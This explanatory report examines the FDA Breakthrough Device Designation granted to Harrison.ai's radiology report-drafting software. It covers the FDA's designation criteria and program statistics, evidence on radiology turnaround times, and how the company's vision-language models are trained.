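# The FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation for Harrison.ai's software that drafts radiology reports

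## What the FDA granted and what the software is for

In late November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to its software for drafting radiology reports. Harrison.ai is an Australian company that makes artificial intelligence (AI) software for reading medical scans. In a radiology report, a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in interpreting scans, describes what a scan shows and what it means for the patient. The software writes a draft, which the radiologist then reviews, edits and signs.

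The designation gives the maker of a promising device priority and closer contact with the FDA, but the company still needs marketing authorization, which is any FDA decision that lets it sell the device. In its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai describes the drafting software as "for investigational use only" and states that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved it. The company can test the software in studies, but US hospitals cannot buy it for routine care. Jarrel Seah, the company's chief medical and AI officer, says the goal is marketing authorization.

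The release's Business Wire number begins with the date 27 November 2026. The release followed a week of product launches by Harrison.ai and advertises the company's booth at RSNA 2026, the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America.

### How a scan becomes a signed report

A radiology report starts when a doctor orders a scan and gives a reason, such as "cough and fever, possible pneumonia". A technologist takes the images, which join a queue on the radiologist's screen. The radiologist reads the order, checks the patient's record, and opens any priors, which are the patient's earlier scans or the reports on them. Radiologists often need this comparison to interpret a finding, which is one thing seen on a scan, such as a fracture. A small lung nodule that has looked the same for five years is usually harmless, but one that has appeared since last year needs an explanation.

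The radiologist then dictates the report, and speech recognition turns the words into text, usually inside a template with two main parts. The findings section describes each structure in the scan, including those that look normal. The impression is a short list of conclusions that answers the question in the order, and a busy ordering doctor reads it first. The radiologist corrects the text and signs it, taking responsibility for the contents, and the report goes into the patient's record.

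Much of this work consists of moving between programs. Imaging Technology News' *Transforming the Radiology Experience Through Integrated AI* (2026) lists separate applications for viewing images, viewing clinical information, launching AI tools, and dictating and finalizing the report. Newer dictation products are designed to shorten the last step. One from Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which MedImaging covered, picks findings out of the radiologist's natural speech and places them in the right sections of the report. The radiologist still has to notice each finding and say it aloud, whereas drafting software produces the text before the radiologist speaks.

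That also separates it from triage software, which flags suspected urgent scans so that radiologists read them sooner, and from detection software, which marks possible findings on the image. Neither kind writes the report. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are true and which are false. A draft report might avoid this problem by replacing typing that the radiologist would have done anyway, or it might make the problem worse, because someone has to check every sentence.

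### An example

Suppose a 71-year-old with heart failure comes to a clinic with a cough and fever. The doctor orders a chest X-ray, and the archive has one from three weeks earlier. The following draft and edits are invented for illustration. An opacity is a patch that looks whiter than normal lung, and a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.

| Part of the report | Draft | After the radiologist's edits |
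|---|---|---|
| Findings: lungs | New patchy opacity in the right lower lung. | New patchy opacity in the right lower lung. Small nodule in the left upper lung, partly behind the collarbone. |
| Findings: fluid | Small left pleural effusion, unchanged. | Left pleural effusion, larger than three weeks ago. |
| Findings: heart | Mildly enlarged. | Mildly enlarged. |
| Findings: lines and tubes | Central venous line in unchanged position. | (deleted) |
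| Impression | Probable pneumonia in the right lower lung. | Probable pneumonia in the right lower lung. Enlarging left effusion. Left upper lung nodule; chest CT recommended. |

The radiologist can keep three of the draft's sentences unchanged (on the opacity, the heart and the probable pneumonia), which saves some dictation. The sentence about the effusion contains an error that matters for a patient with heart failure, and the radiologist can catch it only by checking the earlier X-ray. The draft also describes a central line as if it appeared in the new image, but the line was there three weeks ago and a nurse has since removed it. This error is a hallucination, a statement in generated text that the images and records do not support. It is fairly easy to spot because the radiologist can look for the line in the new image and see that it isn't there.

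The nodule is the hard one to catch because nothing in the draft points to it. A radiologist will find it only by reading the whole image as carefully as if there were no draft, which uses up part of the time the draft saved.

### What the announcement leaves out

Harrison.ai says the software drafts a report from the current image, relevant prior images, the patient's clinical history and the reports on prior studies. All four play a part in the example. The history makes pneumonia a likely explanation for the opacity, comparison with the prior image shows that the effusion has grown, and the stray sentence about the line plausibly came from a prior report.

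The body of the release does not name the type of scan that the designated device reads. This matters because a chest X-ray is often one or two pictures, while a computed tomography (CT) scan can have hundreds of cross-sections, so drafting a report is a different task for each. When Aidoc announced the same designation for its First Read software in June, it described a tool for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Mosaic's drafting tool, the subject of AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*, is also for chest X-rays. Harrison.ai's history doesn't firmly support assuming that its device is too, because the company's three earlier designations, announced in *Harrison.ai Redefines CT Imaging AI with Three FDA Breakthrough Designations* (2025), were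 all for CT.

The indication for use is also missing. This is the condition, patients and purpose for which the FDA designated the device. "Drafts radiology reports" describes what the software does, but not whether the designation concerns, say, adults with suspected chest disease or anyone who has any X-ray. The FDA does not typically explain why a device qualified, according to a June news article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), so the agency is unlikely to provide this information soon.

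Harrison.ai states that the device builds on its radiology foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The next sentence of the announcement mentions the company's newest foundation model, Harrison.Rad 2, which came out the week before. Some coverage has conflated Harrison.Rad 2 with the device. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts*, names it as the investigational model and credits it with the company's headline results, a 49% cut in reporting time and drafts that contained 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed. Harrison.ai attributes those results to its drafts without naming a model version.

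Yesil may be right, but there are reasons for doubt. The FDA had to assess the company's request before granting it, and Harrison.Rad 2 had been public for about a week, though the company could have given the agency an unreleased version. An earlier model fits the description equally well. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes that version as able to draft reports from images, priors and clinical context, which is nearly the same list of inputs. The product may also contain more than a foundation model. In its October 2025 announcement of its CT designations, Harrison.ai said its draft reporting ran on one of its deep learning models "in tandem with its foundation model".

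Test scores for Harrison.Rad 1.5 or Harrison.Rad 2 may be higher or lower than those of the device that the FDA designated.

### The company and its launches

Aengus Tran, a doctor and Harrison.ai's chief executive, founded the company with Dimitry Tran. Its existing business is mostly detection and triage. The company says on its home page, *Global Leader in AI-Powered Radiology & Medical Imaging*, that 3,500 clinicians at more than 1,000 sites use its products. Those sites are in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia, according to Radiology Business' *Imaging artificial intelligence firm Harrison.ai scores FDA breakthrough device designations*.

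Harrison.ai's foundation models are a newer line that began with Harrison.Rad 1 in 2024. Version 1.5 followed in June 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai updates radiology foundation model*. It was trained on about 6 million imaging studies, a third more than its predecessor, and added the ability to compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones and to draft reports in the prose radiologists normally use. The company released it for research and said it was seeking clearance in the United States and Europe. Harrison.Rad 2 followed in November and is also for research use.

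In the same week, Harrison.ai updated its detection products for chest X-rays, brain CT and chest CT, and launched FrontierOS, which it calls "an operating system for radiology with agentic dictation". Its one example of a user is Frontier Radiology, an affiliated practice that reads scans remotely for hospitals. Frontier's recruiting advertisement, *Built by Radiologists. Powered by AI. Designed for Physicians*, introduces the practice as "a member of Harrison.ai Services". In its own job posting, *Area Practice Director*, Harrison.ai Services describes itself as a management company working "in partnership with Frontier Radiology". Neither advertisement states who owns the practice. Frontier's use of FrontierOS shows that the system runs in a working practice, but it is weak evidence that independent radiologists would choose it. Harrison.ai does not claim that Frontier uses the investigational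 drafting device on patients.

### Is there a need for it?

Tran argues that radiologists are under pressure and that draft reports would "give them time back". Tran says that waiting times for scan results have roughly doubled in two years, and that research has linked longer shifts and higher reading volumes to more errors.

For the first step, Tran relies on the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies the economics of radiology. The institute used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, to measure turnaround, the time between a scan and its interpretation. The latest study covers 2.9 million scans in doctors' offices and hospital outpatient departments. According to Imaging Technology News (2026), turnaround rose 60% in 2023 and another 27% in 2024. That makes it 2.03 times the 2022 level (1.60 × 1.27), so "roughly doubled" is correct.

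The trade press has printed other numbers for the same study. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* gives rises of 46.2% in 2023 and 33.4% in 2024. These are almost certainly shares of the whole increase since 2014. With the 12.3% that AuntMinnie gives for 2022 they add up to 92%, which is exactly the portion of the ten-year rise that the researchers place in those three years. Applying the shares to the total rise of 177% recovers the yearly growth rates:

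| Year | Turnaround time (2014 = 100) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 114 | |
| 2022 | 136 | +19% |
| 2023 | 218 | +60% |
| 2024 | 277 | +27% |

The trend is real and recent, but smaller in absolute terms than "doubled" may suggest. The institute's previous study found that the average rose from about 2.2 hours in 2014 to about 4.6 hours in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*. Combining those figures with the growth rates gives an average of around three hours in 2022 and six in 2024.

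Few patients had a delay close to that average. In the earlier study, radiologists read most scans on the same calendar day, but the share they read a day or more later grew 2.5-fold, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Insurance claims generally record dates but not clock times, so the averages probably combine a large majority of scans with no measurable delay and a growing minority that waited overnight or longer, much more than six hours.

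The figures do not establish the cause. The researchers write that their results support the possibility that radiologists are working at or near maximum capacity, and they note that practices may already have extended hours, added weekend shifts and brought back retired staff. That is consistent with Tran's account. But claims data cannot distinguish among the time a scan waits in the queue, the time a radiologist spends looking at it and the time spent writing the report, which drafting software affects most directly.

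The unstated scan type matters here too, because turnaround times have grown at different rates. Between 2023 and 2024 they rose 35.4% for X-rays, 11.6% for CT and 4.5% for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The researchers think it logical that radiologists prioritize CT and MRI, partly because those scans pay more and partly because cancer and surgery patients need them before their next appointment. If Harrison.ai's device reads X-rays, it addresses a fast-growing backlog of short, repetitive reports. Over the whole decade, though, CT turnaround times grew by far the most, 381%, and the earlier study pointed to complex CT scans that take a long time to interpret. A drafted report would help less with those scans if radiologists spend most of the time examining the images.

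For the second step, Tran cites a 2018 study in *Radiology* by Hanna and colleagues. According to Tran, it found that longer shifts and higher volumes were associated with more interpretive errors. Even if the association is causal, whether draft reports would reduce errors depends on how radiologists use the time saved. Reading the same number of scans and going home earlier would shorten their shifts, but filling the time with more scans would raise their volume, the other risk factor Tran mentions.

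Pay gives radiologists a reason to use the time they save to read more scans. Frontier Radiology, for example, offers its radiologists $40 to $58 per relative value unit, a standard measure of how much physician work a scan involves. At a fixed rate per unit, reporting faster raises their hourly pay only if they read more scans.

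## Obtaining a Breakthrough Device Designation

The FDA can designate a device only if it finds that the device could improve the treatment or diagnosis of a very serious disease. Harrison.ai presents draft reports as a way to save radiologists time, but finishing a report sooner does not by itself improve treatment or diagnosis.

Congress created the program in 2016 through section 515B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Breakthrough devices* in the U.S. Code. The FDA's guidance document *Breakthrough Devices Program* (2023) explains most of the details of how the program works. It describes the agency's thinking but does not bind the agency.

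### Filing a request

A company can request designation at any time before it applies for marketing authorization. That application takes one of three forms. In a 510(k) submission, the company argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. A De Novo request is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no such equivalent, and a premarket approval application is mostly for the highest-risk devices. The company has to tell the FDA which of these it plans to file.

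A company can also request the designation too early. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *Breakthrough Devices Around the World* (2026) that the FDA expects candidate devices to be past the concept stage and that preparing a request takes substantial time and money.

On its web page *Breakthrough Devices Program*, the FDA recommends that a request describe the device, its proposed indication for use and the company's earlier dealings with the agency, and argue that the device meets the legal criteria. Each request covers one device and one intended use.

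The FDA then has 60 calendar days to decide. A team of experienced staff and senior managers reviews the request. The agency aims to ask for any missing information by day 30, and a company that answers slowly risks a denial. Owen Faris, a senior official in the FDA's device center, called the timeline tight, according to Citeline's *Sprinting To Approval*.

If the FDA took the full 60 days allowed and Harrison.ai announced the decision immediately, the company submitted its request around the end of September 2026, nearly two months before Harrison.Rad 2 came out. It would have submitted the request later if the FDA decided faster, or earlier if the announcement was delayed.

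The FDA generally does not disclose requests, grants or denials before it authorizes a device for marketing, and it adds the device to a public list only after authorizing it for the designated indication. Until then, the company decides whether to announce a designation, and the public usually depends on its press release. Nobody outside the agency can work out how many requests fail. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reports that even the company does not usually learn the FDA's reasons. So we can say which arguments are available to a maker of drafting software, but not which one persuaded the agency in Harrison.ai's case.

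### The disease criterion

Every designated device must provide for more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating disease or condition. The FDA treats a disease as life-threatening if death is likely unless something interrupts its course, and gives acute stroke, heart attack, cancer and trauma as examples. An irreversibly debilitating condition has a substantial effect on daily functioning, and a short illness that clears up on its own usually does not count. "More effective" means better than the current US standard of care, which for most scans is a radiologist reading without a draft.

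The argument is easy to make when a draft contains a dangerous finding that the radiologist would have missed. In the invented chest X-ray report above, the radiologist caught a lung nodule that the software had overlooked. If the software had caught a nodule that the radiologist overlooked, the draft could have led to an earlier diagnosis of cancer. Harrison.ai claims that its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist missed, which supports this kind of argument. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, the figure is an average across 14 findings that the American College of Radiology classes as "actionable".

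The company's other headline result, a 49% cut in reporting time, is harder to use. Suppose a draft saves a radiologist two minutes on a routine X-ray. That improves the diagnosis of a stroke only if the stroke patient's scan was waiting for a reader, the radiologist spends the two minutes on it, and the shorter wait changes the treatment. Hospitals already try to read urgent scans first, and triage software can help them do it. The long waits in the Neiman Institute's data were for outpatient scans, and most of those patients are not in immediate danger.

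A company might try to argue that its drafting software would improve access to care. The FDA's guidance lets reviewers consider whether a device would help patients who have few options, such as people in areas with too little medical care. Drafting software could let a small number of radiologists cover more rural hospitals. But each report still needs a radiologist, so the company would have to show that those patients wait because of the time it takes to write reports, rather than because of the shortage itself.

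Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of Cognita, which makes a competing drafting tool, told Palmer that the FDA recognizes the need for a breakthrough that increases radiologists' capacity. He may well be right about the agency's view, but capacity is not part of the disease criterion, and a request still has to name a serious condition. The FDA runs a separate Safer Technologies Program for some devices whose target conditions are not serious enough for the breakthrough designation.

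### The four further conditions

A device that meets the disease criterion must also satisfy at least one of four conditions. The middle column below summarizes the law and the FDA's guidance, and the last column applies them to drafting software.

| Condition | What the FDA considers | The case for drafting software |
|---|---|---|
| The device represents a breakthrough technology | Whether a new technology, or a new use of an old one, could lead to a clinical improvement | Easy on novelty, but the company still has to connect the novelty to better diagnosis |
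| No approved or cleared alternative exists | Whether an authorized product for the same indication belongs to the current standard of care | Depends on how the company words the indication |
| The device offers significant advantages over existing alternatives | Potential to reduce hospitalization, improve quality of life, help patients manage their own care, or "establish long-term clinical efficiencies" | Time savings count here |
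| Its availability is in patients' best interest | Whether it brings another specific public health benefit | Possible, though the company would have to say what the benefit is |

The wording problem in the second row matters because the wording of the indication can affect whether the FDA finds an authorized alternative. If the indication is "drafting a report", a company can fairly say that no authorized alternative exists. If it is "detecting a collapsed lung", the FDA might point to existing software that flags the same condition. The company could reply that such software is not the standard of care because few hospitals use it.

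Saving time is relevant, since efficiency appears in the third row. One of the FDA's examples is a product that makes "more efficient or safer clinical operation" possible, but that product is also for a life-threatening or irreversible disease. Time savings can help a device past this stage of the test, but they cannot replace the disease criterion.

For the last row, the FDA gives the example of a test for many infections at once, including rare ones. The maker struggles to find enough samples of the rare infections to prove that the test works on them, and may drop those infections to get the product authorized. Designation could help the maker and the agency find a way to keep them. A company whose drafting software can report a hundred findings, some of them rare, faces much the same difficulty.

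Under the statute, the absence of an alternative is only one of the four options, but press releases can make the test sound stricter. Aidoc (2026), announcing the designation of its own drafting software, says the program is for technologies that significantly advance the diagnosis of severe diseases and also represent an unmet clinical need.

### A reasonable expectation

The FDA decides on designation before a company has finished testing, so it asks only for a "reasonable expectation" that the device could be more effective. This expectation covers what the agency calls technical success (the device could function as intended) and clinical success (a functioning device could improve treatment or diagnosis). Published literature or preliminary data from the laboratory, animals or patients can support either part.

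For drafting software, a company might show technical success with an internal test in which the drafts correctly mention collapsed lungs. For clinical success, it might cite published research showing that radiologists sometimes miss collapsed lungs and that patients do better when treated sooner. The company need not yet have tested radiologists using the finished product, but some data on the device itself is still wise, because NIH's *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023) warns that the FDA may decline a request that lacks performance data even if the design clearly satisfies the criteria.

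Harrison.ai has preliminary data of this kind from a pilot reader study and an internal validation, but it did not state in its announcement whether it gave them to the FDA. Even if it did, the designation would mean that reviewers found it reasonable to expect a benefit for some serious condition, not that the agency had confirmed the 49% or the 63%.

Marketing authorization requires evidence about what the device does. Under the explicit terms of the U.S. Code, the program does not change the standards for any of the three kinds of application. For premarket approval, for example, the FDA must still find a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A maker of drafting software can obtain designation without establishing how often its drafts contain hallucinations or how often radiologists sign those drafts anyway, but leaving these questions open at authorization would be hard to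 defend.

If the likely benefit of earlier access is large enough, the FDA may accept more uncertainty when it approves a designated device and have the company collect some of the data after sales begin. The law provides for this only under premarket approval, so it may not help a drafting product that takes another route to market.

### What the holder gains

The statute requires the FDA to assign a team with a suitably expert leader, put senior staff in charge of overseeing it, communicate promptly and provide a way to resolve disputes quickly. If the agency wants to consult outside experts, it must tell the company the topics at least five business days ahead and let it recommend experts of its own. The company can also choose among several kinds of help:

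- In a "sprint discussion", the two sides try to settle one topic in a fixed period, such as 45 days. In the FDA's example they meet on days 7, 21 and 35, with written feedback and revisions in between, and refer any remaining disagreement to senior managers.
- A data development plan sets out which data the company will collect before authorization and which afterward.
- A clinical protocol agreement records the design of a study in writing. It binds both sides unless they agree to a change or the responsible FDA office director identifies a substantial scientific issue affecting safety or effectiveness.

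The last of these could greatly help a company that makes drafting software, because there is no settled way to test such software. A conventional detection product looks for a short list of findings, and its maker can test each one, but drafts could mention thousands. Palmer quotes Blankemeier as saying that testing every one "would be infeasible". Without an agreement, a company might choose 30 findings, spend a year on a study and then learn that the FDA wanted 60. The company could use a sprint discussion to argue for its choice and then put what it and the FDA agree on into a binding protocol.

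Blankemeier, an interested party, estimates that designation allows each development cycle to take weeks instead of months. This is plausible for the back-and-forth over study design, because the FDA expects to give feedback sooner in a sprint discussion than through its ordinary advice process.

The holder also gets priority review, which puts its applications at the top of the queue and gives them extra reviewers if needed. The FDA cautions that reviews of designated devices may still take longer than those of other devices, since new technology raises new scientific questions. It expects to save time mainly by talking to companies earlier.

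### What it does not gain

Designation does not permit sale or guarantee later authorization. Advice from a sprint discussion is not binding, although the FDA intends to stick to it unless important new issues arise. Morgan Lewis notes that closer contact with the FDA can lead to stricter evidence requirements and more complex trials, which raise costs and may delay a product, especially for a small company.

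A Breakthrough Device designation does not give a company exclusive rights. The FDA can designate several devices for the same use, and it cannot withdraw one company's designation just because another designated device reaches the market first. It can withdraw a designation if the device stops meeting the criteria for other reasons or if the company gave the agency false information.

A designation is harder to get once the FDA has authorized a designated device with the same intended use, because new applicants must then meet the criteria in light of that device. If Cognita's tool reached the market first, Harrison.ai would keep its designation. But a company that had not yet applied could no longer claim that there was no alternative, and would probably have to show an advantage over Cognita's tool. This gives developers a reason to file early, and may be part of why three of them announced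 designations for drafting software between March and November 2026.

### One indication at a time

The FDA grants designation to a device for a particular indication, but the product can do much more than that indication covers. For example, Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that Aidoc is developing First Read to draft text on more than 100 findings. In a footnote to its announcement, Aidoc states that the designation, number Q260882, is for four life-threatening findings, which it does not name.

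The designation covers less than 4% of the findings that First Read is meant to report. A radiologist using the product would see a single draft, which might mention a collapsed lung in one sentence and arthritis of the spine in the next, without marking which findings are designated. The FDA has found a reasonable expectation of benefit for the four designated findings, but this isn't evidence either way about the others.

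If the FDA authorizes a device for an indication other than the designated one, it does not count the device as an authorized Breakthrough Device.

In March 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced a designation for Cognita CXR, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Mosaic owns Cognita and is a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, a large practice. Mosaic says Cognita CXR is the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the designation, and that the designation covers "multiple critical indications". Each request is supposed to cover one intended use, but one intended use might include several findings, as Aidoc's apparently does, or the company might have filed several requests.

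| Software | Type | Announced | Designated for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.ai, obstructive hydrocephalus | CT triage | By October 2025 | Obstructive hydrocephalus |
| Cognita CXR | Chest X-ray drafting | March 2026 | "Multiple critical indications", not named |
| Aidoc First Read | Chest X-ray drafting | June 2026 | Four life-threatening findings, not named |
| Aidoc CARE Chest X-Ray Triage | Chest X-ray triage | September 2026 | Pneumomediastinum and lung collapse |
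| Harrison.ai drafting software | Drafting, scan type not stated | November 2026 | Not stated |

The triage products are easier to interpret. *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software* (Hall, 2026) names both conditions covered by Aidoc's September designation, one of which is pneumomediastinum, or air trapped in the middle of the chest, outside the lungs. A reader can look up each condition and judge how serious it is, which is impossible with "critical indications".

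Harrison.ai's October 2025 announcement, *Harrison.ai Redefines CT Imaging AI with Three FDA Breakthrough Designations*, identifies only one of the three designated tools, a triage tool for obstructive hydrocephalus. This condition, a buildup of fluid in the brain caused by a blockage, can kill quickly, so the disease criterion is easy to meet. The FDA's list shows that the agency cleared the tool in August 2023 under Annalise-AI, the former name of Harrison.ai's radiology business.

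The company now reports 510(k) clearance for two of its four designated devices. The October 2025 announcement mentions only the hydrocephalus tool, so the other clearance probably came in 2026. These clearances show that Harrison.ai can get a designated device cleared by the FDA. They are weaker evidence that it can do the same for the drafting software, which does a different job and needs its own designation and authorization.

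### How many designated devices reach the market

Harrison.ai contrasts its two clearances with the program as a whole, in which "only 16%" of designated devices have ever received marketing authorization. The company's figure was 13% in October 2025 and 15% in March 2026. The FDA's counts broadly support all three numbers:

| Date | Designations | Authorizations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | Almost 800 | 67 | About 8% |
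| 30 September 2024 | 1,041 | 128 | 12.3% |
| 30 June 2025 | 1,176 | 160 | 13.6% |
| 31 December 2025 | 1,246 | 185 | 14.8% |

The 2023 figures are from Citeline's *FDA Breakthrough Device Program Nears 800 Designations*. The next two rows are from FDA bulletins from 2024 and 2025, and the last is from the FDA's program page. The 13% is slightly lower than the June 2025 count implies, perhaps because the company rounded down or used an older count. The 15% matches the December 2025 count.

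The 16% figure is consistent with the recent growth in authorizations. They rose by 25 in the second half of 2025, and another 25 in the first half of 2026 would have brought the total to 210. Palmer put designations at nearly 1,300 in June 2026, and 210 is about 16% of 1,300.

Many of the other 84% are recent, so they haven't necessarily failed. The FDA granted 164 designations in fiscal year 2025 and similar numbers in each of the three years before, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Updates Metrics for Breakthrough Devices Program*. Each new designation enters the total immediately, but the device may need years of development, testing and review before it can be authorized.

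In the extreme case, if every designated device reached the market exactly four years after designation, with about 164 new designations a year, about 656 devices would always be waiting. At the end of 2025, only 590 of the 1,246 designated devices, or 47%, would be authorized, even though none had failed.

The real success rate is lower than that, and the counts allow a rough estimate for older devices. Almost 800 devices had been designated by March 2023, so by the end of 2025 each had had at least two years and nine months to gain authorization. If all 185 authorizations belonged to this group, its share would be about 23%. Some must belong to newer devices, so the true share is lower, but it is probably above the overall 14.8% because older devices have had more time. This suggests that between 15% and 23% of the group had been authorized by then, with more authorizations likely to come.

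The percentage is still a poor guide to one product's chances. The FDA's list mixes heart valves, spinal implants, blood tests and software, which need very different studies. Some companies run out of money or drop a product for commercial reasons, and the percentage does not separate them from companies whose devices did not work. The FDA also counts authorizations rather than distinct products, so Avita Medical's RECELL, a device for harvesting a patient's own cells, appears on the list three times.

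Harrison.ai's own record of two out of four is a very small sample, and one of the four is the drafting software, which was only just designated. A success rate for comparable products would be more useful, but there wasn't one in June 2026. According to Palmer, the FDA had not yet authorized any of these drafting tools by then.

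## Drafting a report from images, earlier scans and clinical history

The kinds of mistakes in a draft depend on how the software produced it. Some products rewrite what the radiologist dictates, and others fill in a template from the results of detection programs. A newer group, including Harrison.ai's foundation models, generates text directly from the images. Harrison.ai moved from templates toward generated text between 2023 and 2026 and has published an account of how it trained one of its models, Harrison.Rad 1.5.

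### Where the findings come from

With dictation software, the radiologist finds every abnormality and the program only handles the words. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, lists two such products from the US company Rad AI: Impressions, "a report generation assistant", and Reporting, a full reporting platform. Impressions writes the impression from the findings the radiologist dictated. Rad AI projects that its reporting products will reach 20% of the US market, or more than 80 million exams a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026).

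Software that only rewrites dictation could introduce errors into the report on the invented chest X-ray of the 71-year-old. If the radiologist dictates "no pneumothorax", meaning that no air has leaked into the space around the lung, the software could drop the "no". It could also put the pleural effusion on the wrong side or write an impression that the findings do not support. The radiologist has a good chance of noticing such errors, having just dictated the correct version. But if the radiologist overlooks the lung nodule, the software has no way to add it. Harrison.ai's claim that its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist missed therefore could not be true of this kind of product.

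HOPPR, another US company, sells Presto, a template-filling product that combines several methods. The practice chooses AI models that extract findings from the scan, and Presto places those findings in each radiologist's template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). Presto also organizes dictated text and copies measurements from bone-density images, scanned documents and ultrasound worksheets.

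If a detection program wrongly flags a nodule, a template turns the false positive into a fluent sentence. A template can also contain a sentence such as "The bones are normal" that stays in the draft unless a program reports otherwise. If none of the chosen programs checks the bones, that sentence has no basis. But conventional detection programs look for a fixed list of findings, so a company can measure the error rate for each one, and the draft cannot include an abnormality outside the list. The practice loses that advantage if it connects Presto to a vision-language model, which the product also allows.

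Software that generates text directly from images isn't limited to a fixed list of findings. Harrison.Rad 1.5 works this way. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Releases Whole-Body Musculoskeletal X-ray Narrative Model* (2026) describes another such model, which accepts up to three views for bone and joint X-rays. These models can describe a rare finding that nobody built a detector for, or connect several findings to a single diagnosis. They can also write plausible but false statements, such as reporting that a central line is in place when it was removed last week.

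### From detected findings to generated text

Harrison.ai's first drafting product, Annalise Reporting, built its text from detected findings. The company's radiology business, then called annalise.ai, announced it on 27 November 2023 in *New reporting feature unveiled at RSNA* (2023). Detection models looked for up to 124 findings on chest X-rays and 130 on head CT scans. The software turned the results into structured statements and combined them into a draft. Annalise.ai promoted this as a way to avoid errors that large language models might introduce. It sold the product in Australia, Britain and parts of Southeast Asia, but not in the United States.

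In September 2024 the company launched its own language-model product, Harrison.rad.1, which it described as a radiology-specific vision-language model in *Harrison.ai launches world-leading AI model to transform healthcare* (2024). At first it gave access only to selected partners, but by its 2025 Launch Day it had opened the model for wider testing. *Harrison.rad.1 is Open* reports Jarrel Seah's argument at the event that one foundation model might replace separate algorithms for every finding, type of X-ray and clinical question.

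At the same event, Harrison.ai demonstrated drafting software that combined the old method with the new one. According to *Harrison.ai Draft Report Generation*, the chest X-ray detection model supplied 124 possible findings and Harrison.rad.1 supplied "clinical understanding". In one demonstration, the draft for a patient with a pneumothorax and broken ribs put the pneumothorax first and added that the structures in the middle of the chest had not shifted. A shift would suggest that trapped air was pressing on the heart, which is an emergency. The rib fractures came next, followed by the normal findings. Harrison.ai said that early-adopter sites were piloting the software and that it met Australian standards.

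By then the company was using the kind of model whose errors it had warned about two years earlier. A detection model can partly protect against those errors. For example, the software could remove a sentence reporting a pneumothorax when the detector finds none. Harrison.ai did not explain whether its software does this, or what happens when the two models disagree.

Harrison.Rad 1.5 followed in June 2026. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5*, Seah writes that the same team built it "independently of our clinical products", which is another reason not to assume that the research model is the device the FDA designated.

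### How Harrison.ai trained Harrison.Rad 1.5

A vision-language model of this type has an image encoder that turns a scan into lists of numbers, a language model that writes the text, and a connection between them. In the technical report on version 1.5, Mall and colleagues describe training the parts separately before joining them. They say this makes training more stable and helps the model learn more from each example.

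#### The language model

Harrison.ai started with an existing language model, which it does not name, and trained it further on radiology reports. Developers usually do this kind of training by having the model predict the next word. For example, in a chest report, the most likely word after "no pleural effusion or" is "pneumothorax".

This step teaches the model the vocabulary and phrasing of radiology. It also lets the model write a convincing report without an image, because reports on similar patients resemble each other. If later training does not link the words closely enough to the scan, the model can write what such reports usually contain instead of what the scan shows.

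#### The image encoder

Harrison.ai then trained the image encoder on about 6 million pairs of images and reports, using contrastive learning. The encoder has to produce numbers that match the correct description of a scan better than they match other descriptions. Mall and colleagues cite two well-known versions of the method, CLIP and SigLIP, but do not print the formula they used. The standard CLIP loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

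$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here N is the number of image-text pairs in a batch, and s<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between image i and description j, from −1 to 1. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how much a difference in similarity counts. The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right description for an image from all the descriptions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for a description. The loss approaches zero as both probabilities approach 1. SigLIP instead classifies each pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

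The wrong descriptions largely determine what the encoder learns. If they are all about wrists and knees, it can pick the right one just by recognizing a chest. Harrison.ai therefore added "hard negatives", wrong descriptions that resemble the right one but differ in a clinically important way. Mall and colleagues do not publish any, so the following example is invented. The scan shows a small effusion on the left. The last column gives the loss, at a temperature of 0.1, for choosing between the correct description and that one alternative.

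| Description | Similarity to the image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 0.80 | |
| Easy negative: "Fracture of the right wrist." | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Hard negative: "Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." | 0.78 | 0.60 |

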